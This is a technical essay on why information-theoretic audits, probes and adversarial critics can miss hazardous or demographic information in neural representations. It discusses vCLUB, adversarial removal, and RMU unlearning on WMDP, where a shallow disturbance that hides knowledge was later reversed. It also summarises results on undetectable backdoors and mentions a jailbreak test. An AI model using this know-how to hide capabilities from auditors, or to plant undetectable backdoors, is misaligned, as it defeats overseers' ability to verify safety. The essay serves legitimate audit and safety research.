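The excess is KL( p(y)p(z) ‖ p(y,z) ), the divergence that defines mutual information with its two distributions swapped. When the information is small, the two divergences are nearly equal, so CLUB gives about twice the true value. A representation that points to the right one of four answers 42% of the time carries about 0.1 bit, and CLUB gives 0.19 bits. The excess grows quickly as the information increases. If the representation puts 97% probability on the right answer and 1% on each of the others, the true value is 1.76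 bits and CLUB gives 4.75, well above the 2-bit maximum. If it reveals the answer completely, CLUB is infinite.

So CLUB is a valid but loose upper bound for anyone who knows p(y|z) or p(z|y). Engineers sometimes know one of these distributions, for example when they build a network that adds Gaussian noise of a chosen size to its output. An auditor who has only sampled activations from a language model knows neither. On multiple-choice questions, an auditor who did know p(y|z) would not need CLUB, because they could average log p(Y|Z) over real pairs and add H(Y), which is already known, to get the mutual information.

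### Replacing the conditional with a trained network

For all other cases, Cheng and colleagues proposed variational CLUB, or vCLUB, which uses the same formula but replaces the true conditional with a trained network q(y|z). They wrote that this version no longer guarantees an upper bound.

It helps to write vCLUB in terms of losses:

vCLUB = (loss of q on shuffled pairs) − (loss of q on real pairs)

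Suppose q assigns the same probabilities to the answers whatever the representation is. Its loss then depends only on how often each answer occurs, which shuffling does not change. The two losses are therefore equal, and vCLUB is zero whatever the true information is. A network that is too small or badly trained will behave this way or nearly so, like the constant critic in MINE. An auditor would then mistake the network's failure to learn for an upper bound of zero.

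The vCLUB estimate can be too low even when its network q has learned something. Suppose a representation completely reveals a four-choice answer, so the true mutual information is 1.386 nats, and q gives the right answer probability a and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Then vCLUB is ¾ log(3a / (1 − a)), and the Barber–Agakov lower bound, H(Y) minus the loss on real pairs, is log 4 + log a.

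| Probability q gives the right answer | Barber–Agakov lower bound (nats) | vCLUB (nats) | True value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.39 |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 2.47 | 1.39 |

The supposed upper bound is below the true value when q gives the right answer a probability of less than about 68%. When q is weak, this bound is barely higher than the lower bound.

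Cheng and colleagues give the exact condition for vCLUB to be an upper bound:

KL( p(y)p(z) ‖ q(y|z)p(z) ) ≥ KL( p(y,z) ‖ q(y|z)p(z) )

In words, the distribution that q implies must be at least as close to the real pairs as to the shuffled ones. An auditor can't check this, because the right-hand side equals the loss of q on real pairs minus H(Y|Z), and H(Y|Z) is the unknown the auditor is trying to bound. Rearranging the condition gives I(Y;Z) ≤ vCLUB, so confirming it requires the same knowledge as confirming the bound.

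They also offer a fallback. If the average divergence between p(y|z) and q(y|z) is at most ε, then vCLUB is either an upper bound or within ε of the true value. It follows that vCLUB + ε is always a valid upper bound. But ε is a limit on the same KL term that separates a probe's loss from H(Y|Z), and anyone who had such a limit could apply it to the probe directly:

I(Y;Z) ≤ H(Y) − loss(q) + ε

This is at least as tight as vCLUB + ε, because vCLUB is never below the Barber–Agakov bound. So for multiple-choice questions vCLUB adds nothing to an ordinary probe, and proving that ε is small is still the hard part. Cheng and colleagues argue that ε will be small because large networks can approximate almost anything. Their supporting analysis covers only a Gaussian conditional with known variance, as the sample size goes to infinity, so it doesn't tell an auditor how many questions to use.

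In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, the estimates did lie above the true mutual information. The data were pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors with 2 to 10 nats of mutual information. The result also held when a cubic transformation made one of the vectors non-Gaussian. However, a small network easily learns dependences this strong, and hazard auditors are looking for weak ones. Cheng and colleagues also tested learned versions of two older upper bounds and proved that these need similar conditions.

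Training with vCLUB alternates between fitting q to the current representation and changing the representation to lower vCLUB, which creates another difficulty. The estimate can fall because the information has been removed or because it has moved into a form that q cannot capture. That may be acceptable when the aim is a better classifier. In one test on handwritten digits, where the true conditional was available, using the learned q gave slightly fewer errors than using the true conditional (1.10% against 1.12%), which Cheng and colleagues attribute to helpful noise. Someone who wants to certify that information is gone has no equivalent of the error rate to check whether training succeeded.

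### How later papers state the bound

Other researchers who adopted the method have tended to leave out the condition on q. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) is a clear example. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot on human preferences, and it easily picks up irrelevant habits, such as preferring long answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues reduce these habits by minimising vCLUB between the reward model's internal states and attributes such as length, format and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

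Their paper states the learned formula as an upper bound without conditions. An appendix offers a proof for "any variational distribution", meaning any q. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to the true conditional, as the 2020 paper did, and then replaces the true conditional with q to get a practical objective. This does not justify the replacement, and the claim is false because a q that ignores its input gives zero even when the true information is positive. Pengyu Cheng, the first author of the CLUB paper, is the corresponding author of this one.

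The error does little harm to Li and colleagues' aims, because they don't use the estimate to certify anything. Their main text explains that the estimate is only as accurate as q, and they refit q in every training batch. Their evidence is the performance of the finished reward models. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, their most strongly debiased version scored 70.2 overall, against 67.4 for an earlier method of removing length bias. It did better on the hard items (64.4 against 47.9) but worse on the easy ones (74.9 against 90.3). These results hold whether or not vCLUB was ever above the mutual information, but an auditor who used the inequality to certify a model would need it to be true.

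Similar statements appear in other fields. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios* (2025) presents maximum-likelihood training of q as ensuring the bound, when it only makes the condition more likely to hold. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) mentions conditions but calls them mild. *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) uses MINE as a lower bound and vCLUB with a Gaussian q as an upper bound. The interval between the two estimates isn't guaranteed to contain the true value. If both networks fail to learn, both estimates will be near zero, and the interval will be narrow and miss the true value.

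*The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026) is more careful. It estimates information in the hidden states of code-writing models and checks that real pairs score higher than shuffled ones. It uses the estimates to rank settings, not as certified values. That seems right, since some of its absolute figures changed by up to a factor of three with the sample size and the method of summarising the activations.

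### Two cases that samples cannot separate

No better formula can fix vCLUB if the formula has to work for all data.

Let the representation Z take K equally likely values, and let Y be a yes-or-no answer. In the coin case, Y is a new fair coin toss for every sample, so the mutual information between Z and Y is zero. In the table case, we toss a coin once for each of the K values before sampling starts and record the results in a table. Y is then always the table's entry for Z, so Z determines Y completely. If K is large, about half the entries are yes, and the mutual information is one bit to within about a trillionth.

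An auditor who sees N pairs, but not the table, can tell these cases apart only if some value of Z comes up twice. Until that happens, every answer in the sample is a coin toss that the auditor has not seen before, and the data have exactly the same distribution in both cases. There are fewer than N²/2 ways to choose two samples, and each two match with probability 1/K. With N = 10,000 and K = 10¹², the probability of any repeat is therefore at most

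N² / 2K = 10⁸ / (2 × 10¹²) = 0.00005

Suppose a method reports an upper bound that is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible distribution. In the table case, it has to report about one bit in at least 95% of samples, whatever the table. The coin case produces the same samples except with probability 0.00005, so the method also has to report about one bit at least 94.995% of the time there, even though the true value is zero. The auditor could give a bound of one bit without collecting any data, because a yes-or-no answer never carries more. With four choices, the same argument gives two bits.

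The argument applies to MINE, vCLUB and any future estimator, however much computing power it uses. It also applies to lower bounds. A valid lower bound has to be zero in the coin case, so it will nearly always be zero in the table case as well. This problem is separate from the ln N limit that McAllester and Stratos proved, because that limit matters only when there is a lot of information, while this problem arises with a single bit. Without assumptions, the auditor can conclude from these samples only that the information is between zero and its maximum possible value.

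A larger sample would help if K were 10¹², because repeats become likely at around a million samples. But a vector of 4,096 16-bit activations has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, and in practice two different questions will almost never produce the same vector.

Hazard questions usually resemble the table case, since each has a fixed answer and almost always its own representation. A method that always reported the two-bit maximum would therefore be useless even though it would usually be correct.

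### Published versions of the result

Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, use nearly the same construction. They let Z be a random number between 0 and 1, divide that range into very many bins, and make the answer a fixed function of the bin. They prove that for any estimator that converges to the true value as data accumulate, and any large enough sample size, some such function makes the estimate close to zero with high probability while the information is at its maximum. They state the result for estimators, and the version for upper bounds follows by the steps above.

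The problem is worse for continuous answers, because mutual information then has no maximum. In another of their examples, Y is usually independent of Z but occasionally an almost exact copy of it. If copying is rare enough, a sample will probably contain no copies, yet making the copies more precise can raise the information without limit. Pichler and colleagues credit the general point to the statistician David Donoho, who showed in 1988 that samples alone cannot give a non-trivial bound on quantities of this kind.

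Statisticians who test for independence have met the same obstacle. *BET on Independence* (Zhang, 2016) proves that for any test and any sample size, there is a strong dependence that the test detects hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. In one example, all the data lie on an 8-by-8 grid of small X shapes. With 20,000 points, the pattern is obvious in a plot, but many standard tests cannot distinguish it from independence. The patterns a test can find depend on the ones its designer had in mind, and the same is true of a critic or a probe.

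*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies confidence intervals for the average of Y at a given Z, which is ½ everywhere in the coin case and either 0 or 1 in the table case. Intervals that are valid for all data can become narrow only if the effective number of values of Z, roughly the number needed to cover most of the probability, is well below the square of the sample size. For 10,000 samples, that means well below 10⁸. The effective number can be larger than the sample size, so an auditor doesn't have to see every value. But knowing exactly how Z is distributed doesn't help, because all the uncertainty is about how Y depends on Z.

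These results assume that the samples are drawn independently. An auditor who instead records activations word by word through one long text has a single connected sequence, which can make testing harder. Yao (2026) proves in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* that no test can reliably determine whether two yes-or-no sequences are independent, even if their statistical behaviour does not change over time and their length grows without limit.

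### Relying on structure

One objection is that language models are not random tables. A table with 10¹² random entries would need 125 gigabytes, about eight times the size of a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. Training also tends to give similar inputs similar representations, so knowledge that a model can use is probably encoded fairly regularly. If so, nearby representations can serve as repeats, and the effective number of values may be far smaller than the number of possible vectors. Lee and Barber make the same point about real data, in which most combinations of features rarely occur.

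This is a good reason to expect probes to find ordinary knowledge, and the coin and the table don't show that measuring information is pointless. But a certificate now depends on an assumption about how the representations are structured. Suppose an auditor sorts the representations into 1,000 clusters and uses 10,000 questions, about ten per cluster. Limiting the number of values makes an upper bound possible, but the bound applies to the cluster labels. It covers the full representation only if a representation's position within its cluster adds no information about the answer. The samples can't confirm that, because fine detail within a cluster looks just like noise. Pichler and colleagues make the general point that data cannot verify regularity assumptions, so support for them has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

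The two-sided guarantee for usable information avoids the impossibility result because it restricts the decoder and makes no assumption about the data. In the table case, the usable information for linear probes is almost zero, so a bound near zero would be correct. But the certificate then depends on the people it is meant to stop having no decoder better than those in the chosen family, which is a strong assumption about anyone who can download the weights and retrain them.

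A dishonest developer could also hide structure deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain kinds of model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test detects, even with full access to the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this work to a restricted class of deep networks, in which altered and honest models are statistically almost identical. Ordinary data poisoning, where an attacker plants altered examples in the training data, seems less powerful. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn a hidden rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many representative examples could learn it too. His result assumes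 that the defender can get those examples, and it does not cover an attacker who changes the weights directly or controls the randomness used in training.

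## Adversarial removal of demographic attributes from text

Critics also miss information in ordinary networks, not just in artificial cases like a random table. Some of the best-documented examples come from fairness research. A company might want a hiring model whose representation of a CV contains no information about the applicant's race or sex, and a popular approach is to train the model against a critic. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this method on tweets. The critic ended training at chance level, but a second critic with the same design could still detect the demographic information.

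### Training against an adversary

The method uses three networks. An encoder turns each tweet into a vector, a task classifier uses the vector to predict something the developer wants to know, and an adversary uses it to predict the protected attribute. The adversary's training minimises its own loss. The encoder and the task classifier are adjusted together to minimise

(task loss) − λ × (adversary's loss)

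where λ sets how much weight the adversary gets. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary does this in one pass. It leaves the vector unchanged on the way forward. On the way back, it multiplies the adversary's gradient (the direction of adjustment that would change its loss) by −λ. The same pass therefore improves the adversary and changes the encoder to make the adversary's job harder. PARS, a later unlearning method for language models, also trains a model against its own probes.

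Some theory supports treating the adversary's failure as removal. If Y is the protected attribute, I(Y;Z) is H(Y) minus the lowest loss that any decoder can achieve. If an adversary reached this loss and still did no better than guessing, the information would be zero. *Towards Motion Invariant Authentication for On-Body IoT Devices* (2019) similarly proves that if all three networks have enough capacity and reach their optimum, the encoder removes everything about the unwanted variable except what is also related to the task. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) describes the adversary's negative loss as a proxy for mutual information.

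The proof assumes an optimal adversary, but training may not produce one. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) points out that errors may arise when the adversary doesn't reach the minimum, and that the adversarial approach gives no upper bound. The paper proposes one, using a network that reconstructs the input from its representation and the protected attribute. Any such network gives a valid bound, however badly it is trained. But the formula subtracts H(X|Y), the entropy of the inputs given the attribute, which nobody knows for real text or images. This term is constant during training, so Moyer and colleagues can ignore it, but an auditor needs its value to calculate the bound.

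### What a fresh classifier found

Elazar and Goldberg's two tasks were to predict whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative and whether the tweet mentioned another user. They removed the emojis and user names first. The protected attributes were race, gender and age, each with two categories. The race labels came from an earlier project that inferred them from the author's location and choice of words, so race was unusually easy to predict from the text. Each dataset had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

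During training, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there for every combination of task and attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. For race in the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the attacker's was 56.0%. The two had the same architecture, training tweets and evaluation tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary | Information at least present (bits) |
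|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.010 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.050 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.021 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.015 |

Adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in the first row but only 1.6 for gender. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the attacker's accuracy for race in the emoji task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The leakage was not limited to unseen tweets, since attackers could also recover the attribute from the encoder's own training tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those training tweets and tested them on the rest, accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%.

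The last column of the table comes from Fano's inequality. With two equally likely categories, H(Y) is 1 bit, and a classifier with accuracy a shows that the representation carries at least 1 − h(a) bits. For 56.0% accuracy this is

1 − h(0.56) = 1 − 0.990 = 0.010 bits

The adversary's 49.0% accuracy gives 0.0003 bits, about 36 times less than the 56% classifier gives for the same encoder. Sampling error on 10,000 tweets is about one percentage point either way, and even 55% accuracy would give only 0.007 bits. Small amounts of information per tweet can also add up. If a 56% classifier made independent errors on 101 tweets by one person, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time.

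These are all lower bounds, so a better attacker might get 60% or 80% from the same vectors.

### Why the adversary's accuracy was misleading

The earlier formula for a probe's loss also applies to the adversary:

adversary's loss = H(Y|Z) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The encoder is trained to raise this loss. As in training with vCLUB, it can do this by removing the information, which raises the first term, or by changing how it encodes the information, which raises the second. The training objective rewards both equally.

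Suppose an encoder stores the attribute as +1 or −1 in one coordinate of its vector, and the adversary has learned which sign means which category. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about every tweet until it learns the new rule. If the encoder keeps swapping them each time the adversary catches up, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50% over training. The representation still carries a full bit of information about the attribute the whole time, and a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder would soon reach 100%.

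Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, saw a similar effect in a network that predicts from a picture whether a tower of blocks will fall. They trained it against an adversary that predicted a misleading visual cue, whether each block would balance on the one below if nothing were on top of it. After 120 passes through the data, they froze the network and kept training the adversary. The adversary's accuracy rose to the level of a probe on a network with no adversarial training. They concluded that training had hidden the cue by "constantly shifting the representation", without removing it.

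The adversarial training still helped with the network's main task. Accuracy on towers where the cue was misleading rose from 66% to 88%, presumably because the part of the network that made the final prediction also had trouble using the cue. This may be enough for a developer who only wants less biased predictions, but it isn't enough to certify an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can freeze the encoder and train a new classifier.

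### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to improve the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, trying values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and training encoders against several adversaries at once. The attacker's hidden layer stayed at 300 units throughout.

Larger adversaries gave inconsistent results. An adversary with 8,000 units reduced the attacker's accuracy for gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units reduced it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, slightly above the figure with no adversary. For race in the emoji task, no larger adversary did better than the original. Raising λ helped for gender and age but not for race, and at λ = 5 the emoji classifier did no better than chance.

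Using five adversaries together gave the most consistent improvement, with attacker accuracy of 54.8% for race in the emoji task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten, the main task couldn't be trained. Elazar and Goldberg also ran a more realistic version of the emoji task, in which race was correlated with the emojis. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% with no adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Enlarging the single adversary raised the attacker's accuracy to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

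They also tried resetting the adversary at intervals and letting it train alone for a while before it influenced the encoder. Neither reduced the leak further. Training the adversary alone first might have helped if its only problem were falling behind the encoder, so lag is probably not the whole explanation, although the adversary could fall behind again once the encoder resumed changing. Whatever the cause, the frozen encoder should be tested with a critic that had no part in training it.

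### Does the leak carry over to new data?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar from the original study, re-examined the gender and age results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They trained attackers on the same collection of tweets and tested them on people whose tweets were not in the training data. On new people from that collection, accuracy was 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender, still significantly above chance. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, it was mostly between 48% and 53%, although age on blogs reached 55.1%.

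Encoders trained without an adversary also leaked almost nothing on these other sources. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had relied on patterns peculiar to one sample of tweets, and that the original experiment hadn't established a general gender or age bias. The gender and age rows of the table are therefore weaker evidence about people in general. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, the attribute involved in both the 63.1% result and the comparison between 49.0% and 56.0%.

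A hazard audit could go wrong in the same way, since a probe may beat chance by exploiting quirks of a benchmark's questions. But if an attacker trained on tweets fails on hotel reviews, the representations of the reviews may still contain information about gender that an attacker trained on reviews could find.

### A theorem about failure in simple settings

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the trouble can arise even when the adversary is fully trained. Their setting is deliberately easy:

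- A frozen network produces a vector in which some coordinates depend on the unwanted concept and the others on the main task.
- A linear classifier can predict the concept perfectly from the concept coordinates alone.
- Training maximises the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples.
- On the examples nearest the boundary of a classifier that uses only the concept coordinates, the task coordinates also predict the concept.

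Under these assumptions, a linear probe for the concept will give some weight to the task coordinates, even though it could be accurate without them. Tilting the boundary slightly towards those coordinates moves it further from the nearest examples, and a small enough tilt doesn't bring any other example too close.

This undermines removal methods that find a concept with a linear probe, delete the direction the probe uses, and repeat. The first deletion can damage the task information or mix it with the concept, and enough deletions can destroy the whole representation. Kumar and colleagues applied one such method to classifiers that did not use the concept to begin with. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and task labels were correlated. (Other methods can remove exactly what linear critics use.)

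They model adversarial removal by adding a trainable linear layer after the frozen network, then a linear task classifier and a linear adversary. They make similar assumptions about the main task, including that its coordinates can predict its labels perfectly. They then prove that a layer can still depend on the concept, yet give the adversary exactly the same accuracy as a layer that has removed it and give the task classifier a larger margin. Under further assumptions about how the labels are correlated near the boundaries, the layer that keeps the concept also scores better on the combined training objective.

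Their illustration uses profession as the task and gender as the concept. A version with six people is small enough to check by hand. The sign of the profession feature gives each person's profession, and the layer outputs a single number.

| Profession feature | Gender feature | Output with gender removed | Output with gender mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.8 |
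| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| −2 | +1 | −2 | −1.8 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −2.2 |

The mixed output is the profession feature plus 0.2 times the gender feature. An adversary that predicts gender by comparing the output with a threshold can get at most four of the six people right from either output, so its accuracy can't show which layer is in use. Training for a large margin favours the mixed output, because the margin for profession is about 1.18 with gender mixed in (1.2 divided by the length of the weight vector) and 1 with gender removed. But all six mixed outputs are different, so a decoder with more than one threshold can identify everyone's gender. The mixed output carries one bit of information about gender, compared with a third of a bit for the output with gender removed. The adversary's accuracy gives the same lower bound of 0.08 bits for both.

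The theorem shows that a harmful solution exists and, with the extra assumptions, that it scores better on the objective than the intended one. It does not establish how often training a deep network will produce such a solution. It also doesn't fully explain the tweet results, because Elazar and Goldberg balanced race against the task labels, though the two could still be correlated among the examples nearest the boundary.

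Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these assumptions, using the language model RoBERTa. They measured a classifier's reliance on the concept by how much accuracy it lost on examples that broke the usual correlation. On the contradiction task, adversarial training reduced this reliance but left it well above zero. On two sets of tweets, it made no significant difference. In one test, adversarial training caused a classifier that had not used the concept to start using it.

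They also criticise Elazar and Goldberg's attacker test, because information can be present in a representation without the classifier using it. That is a fair objection if the question is whether a particular hiring model discriminates. But hazardous knowledge in a downloadable model matters even if the model's current outputs don't depend on it, so the attacker test is more relevant there.

### The same gap in 2026

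The problem also occurs outside text and in newer networks. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding each sample's sex, tissue, measurement platform and source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times in every training step, compared with two adversarial updates of the encoder. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, which looked like successful removal.

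They then trained a logistic regression on the finished representations and could still recover considerable information about the attributes. The amount they recovered mostly declined as they increased the weight on the adversary, but it did not decline steadily or reach zero. The logistic regression, a linear classifier, succeeded once the encoder had stopped changing, even though it was much simpler than the adversary, a neural network with several layers.

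A newly trained critic can also be too simple to detect the attribute. *FairSplit* (2026) splits image representations into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part. Linear probes on the fair part predicted the sensitive attribute with 50% to 64% accuracy when the underlying image model was frozen. A probe with two hidden layers recovered the attribute in every setting.

A newly trained attacker sometimes does no better than the one used in training. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a system that sends data over a noisy channel and hides a chosen attribute by repeatedly refitting an eraser during training. A new, deeper attacker, trained on separate data after the encoder was frozen, scored 57.8% on photographs of celebrities. Its results on this and two other datasets were within one standard deviation of those from the attacker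 used in training. The paper takes this as evidence that the original attacker was not too weak, but says that it does not establish robustness to arbitrary nonlinear attackers.

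## Linear probes on models unlearned for the WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of unlearning hazardous knowledge, introduced a set of questions for measuring such knowledge in language models and a method for removing it. Li, Pan and colleagues also trained new linear probes on the frozen, unlearned models. Partly because these probes scored close to chance, the paper concluded that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. Other researchers have since recovered most of the accuracy that one of these models had lost.

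### Proxy questions

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version had 4,157 four-choice questions. The current one has 3,668, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

A public test on how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so WMDP asks about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous information, lies close to it or forms one component of it. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and the team kept 122 sensitive biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, had similar accuracy on the private and public questions both before and after unlearning. This gives some support for using the public questions as a proxy for the sensitive ones,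 though only for one model and one unlearning method.

Li and colleagues write that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a weapon, but that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help. The claim about low scores assumes that a model that knows the answers will give them.

### How the unlearning works

The first version of the paper used CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter, because the forgetting came from making the activations larger. Li and colleagues therefore replaced CUT with a simpler method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which uses a random direction.

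RMU chooses one layer of the model and a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed. It then trains the model to minimise

(average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text) + α × (average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over harmless text)

where t is a token (a word or part of a word), M(t) is the activation vector at the chosen layer, M₀(t) is the same vector in the original model, and c and α are constants. The first term drives the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that the later layers can't process. The other keeps the activations on harmless text, taken from Wikipedia, as they were. In Zephyr-7B the chosen layer is number 7 of 32, and training changes weights only in layers 5 to 7. The other 29 layers keep exactly the weights they had before.

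This formula doesn't refer to the answers or reward removing facts from the weights. A model could minimise it by detecting hazardous text and then swamping its own activations, while keeping every fact in its weights.

RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP a great deal and hardly changed the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
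|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B lowered its WMDP accuracy less than RMU and did more damage to its general abilities. RMU was still imprecise, cutting Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which are mostly harmless, from 52.4% to 25.9%.

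### The probe test

Because a model may know more than its output reveals, Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe at every layer of the unlearned models to predict which of the four answers was correct. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance in both subjects and for models of different sizes. They conclude that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially", but changes the model enough to prevent recall.

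They also tried an automated jailbreak on Yi-34B, with one question from each subject. The jailbreak worked on the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

Li and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they note that RMU changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In an appendix, they trained an unlearned Mistral-7B further on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP performance came back. The model could have learned the knowledge again from that text, so the result doesn't prove that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Li and colleagues were mainly concerned with companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before serving a model. They state that RMU does not protect open-weight models from relearning.

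### What about 640 questions can show

Half of the biology set is about 636 questions. Each activation vector in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 numbers (7,168 in Yi-34B), so a four-way linear probe has over 16,000 weights to set. When vectors have more numbers than there are training questions, a linear probe can usually fit any answers, even random letters. Its score on new questions then depends on which of the many perfect fits it learns.

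A simplified example shows how much such a probe can miss. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and the answer shifts the activation vector by a distance s one way or the other along a single direction. Every one of the d coordinates also has independent random noise of size 1. The best linear decoder is right with probability Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An auditor who has to estimate the direction by averaging n training examples gets approximately

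accuracy ≈ Φ( s² / √(s² + d/n) )

With s = 0.5, the best linear decoder is 69% accurate. The auditor's probe, trained on n = 636 questions in d = 4,096 dimensions, is 54% accurate. The sampling error on 637 test questions is about 4 percentage points either way, so 54% would be barely distinguishable from guessing. The probe's accuracy implies at least 0.004 bits of information, while the best decoder's implies at least 0.11 bits, about 25 times as much. The auditor would need around 24,000 training questions to reach even 65% accuracy.

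Real activations are easier to probe than this because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions. An auditor can also penalise large weights or compress the vectors first. If a model encodes the correct answer along one of the directions in which its activations vary most, a few hundred questions may be enough to train the probe. As a control, the auditor can train the same kind of probe on the original model. If that probe succeeds but the one trained after unlearning fails, unlearning has changed how the answers appear in the activations, though it may have re-encoded them rather than removed them.

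Accuracy on the test half also has sampling error. For a probe at chance, the 95% range is 25% plus or minus 3.4 points on 637 biology questions, and plus or minus 2.7 points on 994 cybersecurity questions. Testing every layer and taking the best result raises the score expected by chance. If 32 layers gave independent chance results in biology, the best would typically score about 28.5%, though the real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. "Slightly better than chance" could therefore mean that the probes found nothing. But a biology probe that scored 28% could also have a true accuracy as high as 31.5%. At that accuracy, if its errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, its guesses would carry about 0.015 bits per question.

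The model's own answers give a similar lower bound. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B still answered 31.2% of all 1,273 biology questions correctly, about five standard errors above chance. A language model produces its output by applying a linear decoder to its last layer, so at least one linear decoder of that layer reaches this accuracy. Some of the excess over chance probably comes from questions whose wording hints at the answer.

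A larger problem is that the probes read activations, while the claim is about knowledge in the weights. A linear probe can predict the correct letter only if the model has already computed which answer is right. RMU disrupts that computation from layer 7 onwards, so the probe may fail even if the later layers still store every fact. Deeb and Roger make the same criticism, noting that jailbreaks still work on RMU models even though probes score poorly.

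The null result supports the narrow conclusion that a linear decoder trained on about 640 examples can extract little information about the answers from these activations. It isn't an upper bound even on V-information with linear probes, because the finite-sample guarantee is useless for a probe family that can fit random labels. Other kinds of probe, such as the generative probes used in PARS, might also find more information.

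### Recovery after removing the disturbance

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, spent a few days examining the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. On hazardous prompts, its activations stayed close to the original model's until layer 8, where they abruptly changed direction and became much larger. The model then produced gibberish. RMU's training objective rewards this behaviour.

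When Arditi and Chughtai stopped the model from adding this disturbance, it wrote coherent text again. It also regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. Applied to Li and colleagues' scores, that means roughly 54% and 35%. The biology figures can be converted into bits per question, again with errors spread evenly:

| Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology | Accuracy | Information at least present (bits) |
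|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 0.48 |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 0.014 |
| After RMU, with the disturbance removed | about 54% | 0.28 |

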